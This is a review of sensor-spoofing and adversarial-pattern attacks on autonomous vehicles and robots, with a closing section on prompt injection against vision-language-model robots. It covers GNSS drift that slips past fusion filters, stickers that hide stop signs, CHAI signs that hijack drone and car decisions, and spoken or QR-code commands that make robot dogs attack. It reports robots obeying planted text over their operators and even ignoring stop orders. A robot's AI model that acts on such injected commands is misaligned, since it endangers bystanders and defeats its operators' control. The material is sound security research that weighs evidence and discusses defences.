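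The evidence is therefore at level 3 for LiDARs as products, but at level 2 for a complete vehicle. Sato and colleagues did not test a robotaxi, which might well notice such a large patch of random points and slow down. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) also stresses that LiDAR spoofing is hard to sustain against moving targets because it requires precise aiming and continuous contact. That paper studies a different method, in which a light signal activates malware already inside the LiDAR. Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies of their findings, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate before publication.

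### Satellite positions that drift

A GNSS receiver also computes distances from travel times, but the signal travels only one way, from the satellite to the receiver. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, so each measurement contains an error:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver has to find three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A forged signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late adds 30 metres to the measured distance to one satellite. If all the signals are late by the same amount, the receiver sets its clock wrong but still calculates the correct position. A spoofer therefore has to forge a set of signals whose delays agree on one false position.

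Because a sudden jump in position would look suspicious, a careful spoofer starts with signals that match the true position but are slightly stronger than the real ones, so that the receiver switches to them unnoticed. The spoofer then slowly moves the false position away from the true one.

Todd Humphreys and two students from the University of Texas at Austin tested this in June 2013 on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off the Italian coast, the students broadcast faint false signals from the upper deck (UT News, *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, 2013). The team had the owner's permission (MarineLink, *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*). The captain and crew also knew about the test, but the course changes were too subtle for them to notice (The Maritime Executive, *How to Steal a Ship*).

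Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) found in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the attack is hard to detect because ocean currents constantly push ships off course, and a spoofer can make the false drift look like the effect of a slowly changing current. When the chart shows the ship drifting to the left, the crew or autopilot steers right. If the drift is false, this correction takes the ship off its route while the chart shows it returning to the planned line.

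The test reached level 3, since the yacht was a private vessel with commercial equipment. It did not show how well the attack would work from a distance, because the transmitter was on board. The yacht was also out of sight of land, so the crew had few other ways to check their position. A self-driving car, by contrast, has wheel sensors, an IMU and often a LiDAR map, and its fusion filter usually rejects satellite positions that differ too much from its prediction.

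An attacker can get past this check by shifting the false position slowly. Suppose the filter rejects any position more than 3 metres from its prediction and gives accepted positions a weight K of 0.2. It would reject a sudden jump of 10 metres. But if the attacker keeps the false position 2.5 metres from each prediction, always in the same direction, the filter accepts it and moves its estimate by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 metres each time. After 20 steps, the estimate is 10 metres wrong.

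This example assumes that no other sensor corrects the position. If LiDAR map matching halved the remaining error after every step, the estimate would never be more than 1 metre wrong. The attacker would then need to find a place where LiDAR works poorly, such as a road with few landmarks, or attack the LiDAR as well. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false route can evade fusion checks entirely if it fits both the car's real movements and the road network. The paper names FusionRipper, from 2020, and Ghost Navigator as attacks on such fusion systems. The attacker often needs to know the vehicle's position, route and destination, which are easier to learn for a bus than for a taxi.

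Detection methods try to use the way small differences add up. In Sabir, Pang and Ashraf's *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model compares the distance travelled as measured by GNSS and by the car's motion sensors. On two of three real-world datasets, it did better than the other models tested, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and 1 is perfect.) *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) instead sets its alarm threshold at the largest difference between GPS and the in-vehicle sensors that occurs normally. The threshold alone would not catch an attacker who stayed within that range.

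*SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes GPS spoofing as more mature than other sensor spoofing. GPS spoofing also has the clearest level 4 evidence, since satellite interference in war has affected many unwilling targets. But the tests on recorded driving data are at level 1 and do not show that a drifting GPS position would steer a commercial car off the road.

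### Shifting the match between LiDAR and map

Attackers can target LiDAR map matching itself. Autoware and Apollo both support a matching method called the normal distributions transform (NDT). The software divides a stored three-dimensional map into small cubes and describes the points in each cube by a normal distribution. It then shifts and rotates the latest LiDAR scan until the scan fits these distributions as closely as possible, which gives the car's position. Each search starts from the previous position estimate.

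NDT ignores points that have no map structure nearby, so a false wall in the middle of the road has no effect. In *WIP*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) instead simulated a false wall that starts where the real one stands and slides away at 0.1 metres per second, and the position estimate follows it. Each wrong estimate becomes the starting point for the next search, so the error can persist even after the attack ends.

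The attack was tested in four simulated scenes with a car waiting at a traffic light. The largest position errors averaged between 8.7 and 23.9 metres, depending on the scene. When the software also used the IMU and the car's speed, these averages were still between 7.0 and 12.3 metres. In two rural scenes, the attack changed only five or six of the about 300 points that remained after the software simplified the scan.

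The team then let the simulated car drive on. With an error of 4.9 metres, it turned right too early and entered the opposite lane. With an error of 6.4 metres, it turned left onto the pavement, where it stopped after its LiDAR detected guardrails and plants. In both cases, the software calculated that the car was already past the stop line, so the car did not respond to the traffic light.

This would be harder on a real road. At 0.1 metres per second, moving the wall 5 metres takes 50 seconds, a long wait at a red light. The simulated LiDAR was a VLP-16, the only model on which the nine-LiDAR study could inject chosen patterns. Even on that model, Sato and colleagues measured errors of about 35 centimetres in a false pattern's position between scans, while the false wall should move only 1 centimetre per scan at 10 scans a second. The errors might average out, but the simulation did not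 include them.

Cruder attacks have worked on real equipment. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked a small ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. Removing points from its LiDAR scans caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three localization programs. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. Adding false points was more effective than removing them in simulation but less effective outdoors, because the device could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines. It caused outdoor errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The programs used LiDAR alone, and the attack depended on finding open places where most of the useful landmarks lay in one direction.

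In March 2026, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues), from the same group, removed part of this restriction. The attack injected false flat or corner-shaped walls that moved towards and away from the LiDAR, slowly enough that the software did not reject them as errors. In simulations of a university campus, it caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of runs, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. Two of the three programs tested combined LiDAR with an IMU. With a real VLP-16 indoors, the success rate was nearly 100%, although this came from processing recorded attacks 100 times with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks.

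Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against newer LiDARs with timing randomization or fingerprinting. They also propose a defence that compares the position estimated from LiDAR with data from the IMU and wheel sensors, and temporarily switches to those sensors if the two disagree. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. The evidence for attacks on LiDAR localization is level 2, and the dangerous turns have occurred only in simulation.

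### Cameras, radar and motion sensors

A laser aimed at a camera can saturate pixels or add coloured shapes to the image. Earlier versions of this attack needed constant adjustment. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied fixed patterns of bright streaks and green circles that need none. These patterns made object recognition less accurate and disrupted the fusion of camera and LiDAR data. The paper's detection system recognized attacks with more than 90% accuracy on a small computer. The attack results are evidence of model-level success, probably at level 1, and do not show how a car would respond.

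Car radars usually send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and they calculate distance from the difference between the frequency they are sending and that of the echo. If the frequency rises by 15 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond and differs by 5 megahertz. An attacker who sends back a signal that differs by 6 megahertz makes the object appear to be 60 metres away. To fake a speed as well, they must change the signal consistently from one frequency sweep to the next. A jammer only has to raise the noise until the radar can no longer detect the real echoes. Sato and colleagues argue against relying on sensor fusion alone, citing earlier research that found vulnerabilities in car radars.

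Sound can disturb an IMU because many IMUs contain tiny masses on springs. Sound at the right pitch makes a mass vibrate strongly, and the electronics may record the vibration as movement. Sampling can turn this rapid vibration into a slow false signal. If the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 5,001 cycles a second looks like one of 1 cycle a second, and one of exactly 5,000 looks like a constant acceleration. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a position error of 5 metres in 10 seconds. Filtering out high frequencies before sampling prevents much of this error.

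Xu and colleagues include IMU spoofing among the techniques that attackers could use to build further attacks on robotic vehicles, based on a judgement of feasibility rather than a measured success rate. If IMU spoofing worked on a moving car, it would also weaken the defences against LiDAR and GNSS spoofing that use the IMU as their reference.

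## Printed patches and objects that mislead perception

An attacker who sticks an adversarial pattern on a road sign needs no transmitter and does not have to aim at a moving car. Such a pattern is hard to design because the same pattern must work from different distances and angles and in different light.

### Why the attacker averages over many views

An attacker can make a model mislabel a digital image by changing its pixels so slightly that nobody notices. Such changes often stop working when the image is printed. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, list several causes, including colour loss in printing, misplaced stickers and changes in light, background and viewing angle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers concluded from such failures that physical attacks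 were not a threat.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included these disturbances in the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for a pattern that works on average over many randomly altered views of the object. ("Expectation" is the mathematical term for an average.) Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same principle to road signs. In their formula, the attacker chooses the change d that makes this sum as small as possible:

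average over all i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M × d)), y) + λ × size(M × d) + P(M × d)

- xᵢ is one of many pictures of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. Some are real photographs, and software adds variations by cropping, brightening or distorting them.
- d is the change in colour at each pixel, and M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the change to the places where the stickers will go.
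- Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in picture i.
- f is the model under attack, y is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.
- size(M × d) measures how large the change is, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small.
- P is a penalty for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. It is zero if every colour in the pattern is printable.

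Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0 in a picture taken from 10 metres but 3 in pictures from 5 and 20 metres, so its average loss is 2. Another has a loss of 1 in all three pictures, so its average is 1. An attacker who used only the 10-metre picture would choose the first pattern, which may rely on pixel values that occur only in that picture. An attacker who minimised the average loss would choose the second. Printing also shifts colours and blurs details, so a pattern that already tolerates random changes in colour and sharpness has a good chance of still working once printed.

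Athalye and colleagues simulated lighting, camera noise and a 3D printer's colour errors to design a surface pattern that would mislead an image classifier, then printed it on a model turtle. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only two. The method worked less well on a baseball, which the classifier labelled as "espresso", the intended label, in 59 of 100. A pattern that has to work in a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object's appearance more, which makes it easier for people to see.

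### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues presented the best-known test at a computer-vision conference in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier mislabelled the sign in photographs from all 15 positions tested, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. Some results were close. At 1.5 metres and 15 degrees, its confidence was 39% for the speed limit and 30% for the stop sign.

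The team then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) with a phone camera on the car and tested every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames filmed from the moving car.

However, the team had built both classifiers itself and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less exact, partly random cropping, the success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. The tests did not include self-driving software, so the attacks succeeded only against the classifiers. Other researchers later tried sign attacks on commercial cars, which is a much harder test.

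*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a variant in which the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of on the sign. The attacker then doesn't have to alter every object, but does need access to the robot.

### Hiding and appearing attacks on detectors

A car uses a detector to locate and label objects such as road signs. In a hiding attack, the detector misses a real object, so the car might drive through a junction without stopping. In an appearing attack, it detects an object that isn't there, so the car might brake on an open road.

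Object detectors at first seemed hard to fool. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed adversarial signs, simulated a car driving past them and found the YOLO detector very difficult to fool. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu's group used data from Eykholt's team and found that the sticker attack did not fool standard detectors either.

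Hiding a stop sign from an object detector is hard partly because the detector makes many predictions for each image. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. It scores each box by multiplying its confidence that the box contains an object by the probability of the most likely label, and keeps the box if the score exceeds a threshold. To hide the sign, the attacker has to bring its score below the threshold in every box, while an attack that makes the detector report a nonexistent object needs only one box above it. The sign also moves from cell to cell as the car approaches, so the attacker's pattern has to work in all of them.

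Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore added random positions and rotations to the averaging and used the highest stop-sign score in any box as the loss. They filmed the altered sign, starting from 9 metres away and continuing until it left the picture, and ran YOLO v2 on the recordings. They also tested a transfer attack by running Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used to design the pattern. The table shows the share of images or frames in which each attack succeeded.

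| Attack | Model | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, wrong label (2017) | First sign classifier | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, wrong label (2017) | Second sign classifier | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster over the sign, hiding (2018) | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, hiding (2018) | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster over the sign, hiding (2018) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |
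| Stickers, hiding (2018) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 58.9% | 18.9% |

YOLO v2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames and detected it in the other 84, so the 63.5% success rate is a share of frames, not of a car's approaches to the sign. A car that acts on the majority of frames would probably miss the sign, but one that remembers a sign after a few detections would not. In a preliminary appearing attack, several stickers on a wall and a cupboard caused YOLO v2 to report stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

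Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the attack range to distances of 25 metres and angles of 60 degrees. To hide a real stop sign from the detector, they covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers. To make the detector report an object that wasn't there, they used a poster 60 centimetres square with one pattern inside another, for long and short distances. They filmed both with phones and ran YOLO v3 on the videos.

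The hiding attack worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It also worked better at 60 degrees (83%) than head-on (60%). The appearing attack worked better up close. On a cloudy day it succeeded in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, but on a sunny day its success rate fell rapidly beyond 15 metres. A distant sign covers few pixels in the image, which makes a real sign easier to hide but a fake one less likely to be detected as a sign.

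At 60 km/h, the car's braking distance is about 20 metres. A hiding attack is therefore most effective where the car should start braking, and an appearing attack is most effective when the car has little time to check what it has detected.

In a head-on test against YOLO v3, hiding succeeded in 31% of frames on average when the averaging used random backgrounds, and in 53% when it used backgrounds in which stop signs usually appear. The rate rose to 60% when the team optimized the pattern to disturb the model's intermediate calculations as well as its final output.

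### Patterns on the road and projected lines

Lane-keeping software calculates a path, so an attacker can aim for a sideways error instead of a wrong label. In 2021, Sato and others showed that patterns on the road surface can make automated lane-centring software leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. A small error is enough, because a car heading 2 degrees off course at 100 km/h moves sideways by about 1 metre per second. At that rate, a 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane crosses the line in just under a second.

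An attacker can also project false lane lines onto the road and remove them by switching off the projector. The same 2026 paper compared this "phantom" attack with four other classes of attack on small self-driving platforms. The tests used two robots, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but all the figures below are from the Yahboom. The Yahboom followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using one camera and a neural network that predicted the point on the road to steer towards. There were ten runs per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

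Only the projection was a physical attack. For the others, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software or network:

- FGSM, a single-step adversarial attack, changes all the pixels of an image once in the direction that increases the model's error.
- PGD, an iterative attack, repeats smaller steps of this kind, here ten times.
- Man-in-the-middle attacks alter the camera image before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the motors.
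- Denial-of-service attacks delay or drop camera frames.

Steering deviation in the table is the average difference from the mean steering value in normal driving, on the robot's own scale.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| FGSM | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
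| Noise added to the image | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic image | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Replaced model output | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |

The projector disturbed the steering as much as FGSM did, without access to the robot's software. It also left the processing time and frame rate almost unchanged, so a monitor that measures only the computer's workload would not detect the attack.

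The PGD result needs more caution because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack while the robot was driving, which explains most of the slowdown. A printed pattern doesn't cause this delay because the attacker calculates it in advance. FGSM and PGD could also change each colour value by up to about 57 of 255 levels, which is clearly visible. Replacing the model's output had the largest average effect, but its standard deviation was 0.708, almost as large as the average.

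These level 2 results come from laboratory hardware. The researchers measured steering commands but did not record how far the robot strayed from its path. The robot also had no LiDAR or radar data that could have conflicted with the projected lines.

### Objects that fool camera and LiDAR together

Sensor fusion can in principle defend against printed patterns in general, as long as one sensor is right. A sticker changes an object's colour but barely changes its shape, so a LiDAR can still detect the object and the fusion software can correct the camera's error. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to make one object that both sensors would miss. They changed the object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points.

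Cao and colleagues' method starts with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface consists of many connected points. Software moves these points slightly, calculates what the camera and the LiDAR would record, and repeats this until both detection models miss the object. The LiDAR part was difficult because many LiDAR detectors divide space into cells and calculate features from the points in each one. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing and occasionally causes a jump, and the software cannot calculate which direction to try next. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp boundary with a smooth approximation.

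The researchers tested the objects by inserting them into 100 recorded driving scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which is the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h). They used detection models from Apollo and Autoware and counted a success only if both the camera and LiDAR models missed the object, since no rule for combining the two results could then recover it. The cone and a bench succeeded in all 100 scenes, and a child's toy car in 91 to 97, depending on the models. The attack needed full knowledge of those models, but toy cars designed for one camera-LiDAR pair still fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

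The changes were small enough to pass for wear. The points on the cone moved by 3.3 centimetres on average, and 105 survey participants generally found the altered cone no more suspicious than the original. Random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result. Averaging over positions again raised the success rate, from about 80% to about 96% at distances of 5 to 35 metres.

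The physical tests were more limited. The team drove a car with a LiDAR around a full-size printed cube on a real road. An older Apollo model detected the cube in 1 of 108 LiDAR frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. The team then lost access to the car, so it tested camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road, with a cone about one-seventh of full size. Both models missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at one. In a transfer test with a different LiDAR model, the altered cone went undetected at 17 positions, but the ordinary cone also went undetected at four.

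The miniature cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, much closer than the 7 metres a car needs to brake at 25 mph. The physical test therefore does not show that a car would fail to detect the cone for long enough to hit it. The evidence for collisions comes from a simulator, in which a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The simulated collisions are level 1 evidence, and the physical tests of printed objects are level 2.

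Adding radar as a check on LiDAR and cameras may not prevent these attacks, because Khan and colleagues cite research by Zhu and others on objects that interfere with all three sensors at once. Tesla's driving systems intentionally omit LiDAR and radar, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, so an attacker has to deceive only the cameras.

### Patterns spread over two pedestrians

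A pattern beside the road is in view only briefly, and one on a T-shirt is much smaller than a road sign. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome both limits by splitting a pattern between the shirts of two pedestrians walking beside the car. The researchers disguised a stop-sign pattern as a red camellia and printed half on each shirt. One pedestrian walked slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up from the camera's position.

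They designed the pattern on YOLOv5 and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator against Simlingo, a driving program that uses a language model to interpret camera images. Of the driving programs they considered, only Simlingo reliably stopped for stop signs. They ran the test at a junction after removing its real stop sign, and counted a success only if the car stopped completely and Simlingo reported a stop sign as the reason.

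With both pedestrians walking, the car stopped in 5 of 10 runs. It never stopped when they stood still, or when a single pedestrian wore the whole pattern. The researchers conclude that the false sign must be large and stay visible for long enough to affect the car's behaviour. Earlier research they cite also used movement. A drone carried a printed image in front of a second drone, which stopped following a person and followed the image instead.

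The control runs make the role of the adversarial pattern less certain. When the two walking pedestrians wore an ordinary picture of a camellia, the car stopped in 3 of 10 runs, and with blank shirts it stopped in one. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the camellia could easily be chance (p = 0.65 in Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses elsewhere). The difference between the adversarial pattern and blank shirts is not statistically significant either (p = 0.14).

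Simlingo's own reports support the same conclusion. They contained about 14 stop signs for every pedestrian with the adversarial pattern, and about 26 with the ordinary flower. On YOLOv5, the model used to design the pattern, the pattern succeeded in 32.6% of cases and the ordinary flower in 0.7%. The optimization clearly worked on YOLOv5, but most of the effect on Simlingo may have come from a large red shape that looked a little like a stop sign. If so, two people in ordinary flowered shirts could accidentally stop a car using such a model.

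## Attacks on robots controlled by language and vision-language models

If a robot's model can read, an attacker can use written instructions rather than a wordless pattern like the one on the shirts that stopped a simulated car. A conventional sign detector has a fixed list of labels, so it can't interpret the word "proceed" on a poster. A vision-language model can read the poster, work out which action it calls for and add that action to the robot's plan.

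### Why words in a scene can act as commands

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the structure of such a model in one line:

output = L(V(image), T(instruction))

T converts the written instruction into vectors (lists of numbers), and V converts the camera image into vectors of the same kind. The language model L processes both sets of vectors together and outputs an answer such as "stop". Suppose the owner of a delivery robot has told it to wait at the kerb, and a poster across the road reads "cross now". Both texts reach L as vectors, with no reliable mark of who wrote them. Developers can train L to give the owner's words more weight, which makes it more likely to follow them, but a suitably designed poster may still override the instruction.

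This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the robot's normal interface. Attackers can also use that interface to get a robot's language model to accept requests it would otherwise refuse. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot may still act unsafely even when its model refuses in words.

A car that ignored all text it saw as a defence could not follow a road worker's handwritten detour sign. Burbano and colleagues also consider having robots accept instructions only from authenticated people. They expect this to work in a home, where the robot can recognise everyone in the household, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where a stranger may have a good reason to direct it.

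### The CHAI experiments

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. In the study, the attacker can place a sign in view of the robot's camera but cannot touch the robot or its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the robot's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, which is a considerable advantage.

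The attacker has to choose the wording w and the colours c of one sign that will work in many images, because they cannot know exactly what the camera will see. They try to maximize this number:

how many images i satisfy f(p, image i with sign (w, c)) = the answer the attacker wants

Here f is the whole model and p is the developers' standing instruction. Even with only ten possible phrases, the attacker can choose from so many colours for the letters and background that there are almost 3 quadrillion combinations, too many to try them all.

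Burbano and colleagues split the search into two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes short phrases, is given feedback on which ones fooled the target, and proposes more until it has a list of promising ones. In the second, an optimizer tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful and concentrates its next attempts around them. It chooses wording and appearance together because a phrase that fails in one pair of colours may succeed in another.

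The team tested three tasks:

- In an emergency landing, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker put a sign on the other one.
- In driving, a research system named DriveLM asked the model a series of questions about road images and then chose an action. The attacker wanted the car to drive on or turn when it should have braked for pedestrians, for example.
- In tracking, a program named CloudTrack helped a police drone look for a Santa Cruz patrol car, and the attacker put a false police label on a civilian car.

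Each task used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. "New images" are ones the optimizer had not used.

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | New images, with sign | Images used in the design, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
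| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

The most quoted result, an 81.8% attack success rate in driving, is for GPT-4o. The team used real road photographs, as UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* confirms, and added the signs digitally, although press reports have described the test as a simulation. No car moved, so the figure measures only the attack's success against the model. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new driving images even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 51.3% rate.

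GPT-4o was the more vulnerable of the two models on new images in all three tasks. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its ability to read text better. If they are right, a more capable model is not necessarily safer, though the study tested only two models, both from 2024.

The tracking attack also differs from the other two in that its text, "Police Santa Cruz" on a car door, is a false label rather than an order. It might fool a person as well. To choose it, the attacker had to know what the police were searching for.

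Wording generally mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimized colours succeeded in 6.3% of images, while good phrases in plain colours succeeded in 25.5%. Optimizing both raised the rate to 72.8%. In one driving scene, the word "Proceed" failed in one pair of colours and succeeded in another. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the study, said the team does not yet understand why such changes matter. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read.

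Two further tests went beyond single images. In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and lighting kept changing. The attack succeeded at system level, but at level 1.

The other test used a small robot car in a university hallway. A second robot car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The team placed printed copies of the optimized signs either on the blocking car or beside it. With GPT-4o, the rate of "proceed" commands rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% with the sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

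These percentages appear to count wrong commands rather than collisions, because the evaluation used photographs taken from the car in different positions and lighting. The evidence is at level 2. GPT-4o's explanations indicate that better perception would not have corrected its decision to proceed. It recognized the blocking car and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

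### Whether this threatens cars on the road

A representative of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that the CHAI attack would matter only if a single vision-language-action model did all the sensing and control. Mobileye does not regard CHAI as a problem for its products because they combine several models, whose outputs can overrule one another, with mathematical safety rules. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relied solely on a vision-language model.

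Mobileye has a commercial interest in this answer because it sells the kind of system it describes. But the answer fits what is known of Waymo's cars, in which the vision-language model is only one part of the driving system. If a sign caused that model to direct the car into a crosswalk, the LiDAR would still detect the pedestrians. The CHAI driving test had no such independent check. Tesla's cars have fewer independent sensors than Waymo's, though that alone does not show that a sign could control them.

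The reply is weaker for decisions that other sensors cannot check. A LiDAR can show that a road is clear, but not whether a "road closed, turn left" sign is genuine. A fake sign could send a robotaxi the wrong way without creating a collision risk that a safety rule could detect. A stored map might show that the sign is fake. Mobileye also collects data on how other cars respond to a sign, so its system can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers ignore, but a sign that appears for only a few minutes would leave little such data.

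The word "solely" therefore makes the condition too strict. A model can do harm when it controls one decision that nothing else checks, even if it shares the rest of the driving with other software. The claim about production cars is also weak evidence, since it comes from one anonymous source in February 2026. Mobileye's argument is sound for the danger that CHAI tested, in which a car drives at people because of the text on a sign, but no one has published a CHAI test on a commercial car to confirm it.

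Many smaller robots have no LiDAR-based planner or traffic rules to contradict the language model's output. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, by a university researcher, argues for keeping a robot's safety separate from the AI model's decisions. Mobileye, a company, takes a similar position.

### Robot dogs that obey speech and leaflets

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team named BT6 demonstrated attacks on a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that these attacks used only the dog's own microphone and camera. In one, people near the dog spoke phrases that it treated as part of its situation, and it could then choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, a QR code contained an instruction to find a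 person in black shoes, run up and jump.

BT6 distinguished three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, the attacker may in effect replace the operator as the source of commands, or the robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders. The third is especially serious because the robot could ignore an operator's order to stop.

Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The team probably connected the Google models to the dog themselves, so the evidence is best treated as level 2. It does show that such attacks can still work on models newer than the 2024 ones in the CHAI study.

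A simpler demonstration took place at CYBERSEC 2026, a security conference in Taiwan. VicOne, a Taiwanese company that sells security for cars and robots, had trained a VLA for a robot dog. The dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and drew a heart with its front legs when it saw one of a smiling woman. A researcher then placed a conference leaflet in front of the woman's picture. The leaflet had large bold words about combat posture, readiness and hostile intent, and the dog raised its paws to punch, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*.

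VicOne, which sells protection against such attacks, gave this demonstration on stage rather than as a controlled experiment. It had trained the model and chose the pictures and the leaflet. The leaflet also covered part of the woman's picture, which may have contributed to the change. A leaflet with harmless text in the same position would have tested this, but iThome mentions no such comparison. The CHAI results make VicOne's explanation plausible, but the demonstration adds little independent evidence.

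### The voice takeover in Shanghai

In autumn 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. The robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes an account in which the researchers hijacked the robot with spoken commands, the robot passed the attack by short-range radio to a second one that was offline, and on a hostile command the robot walked up to a mannequin and struck it.

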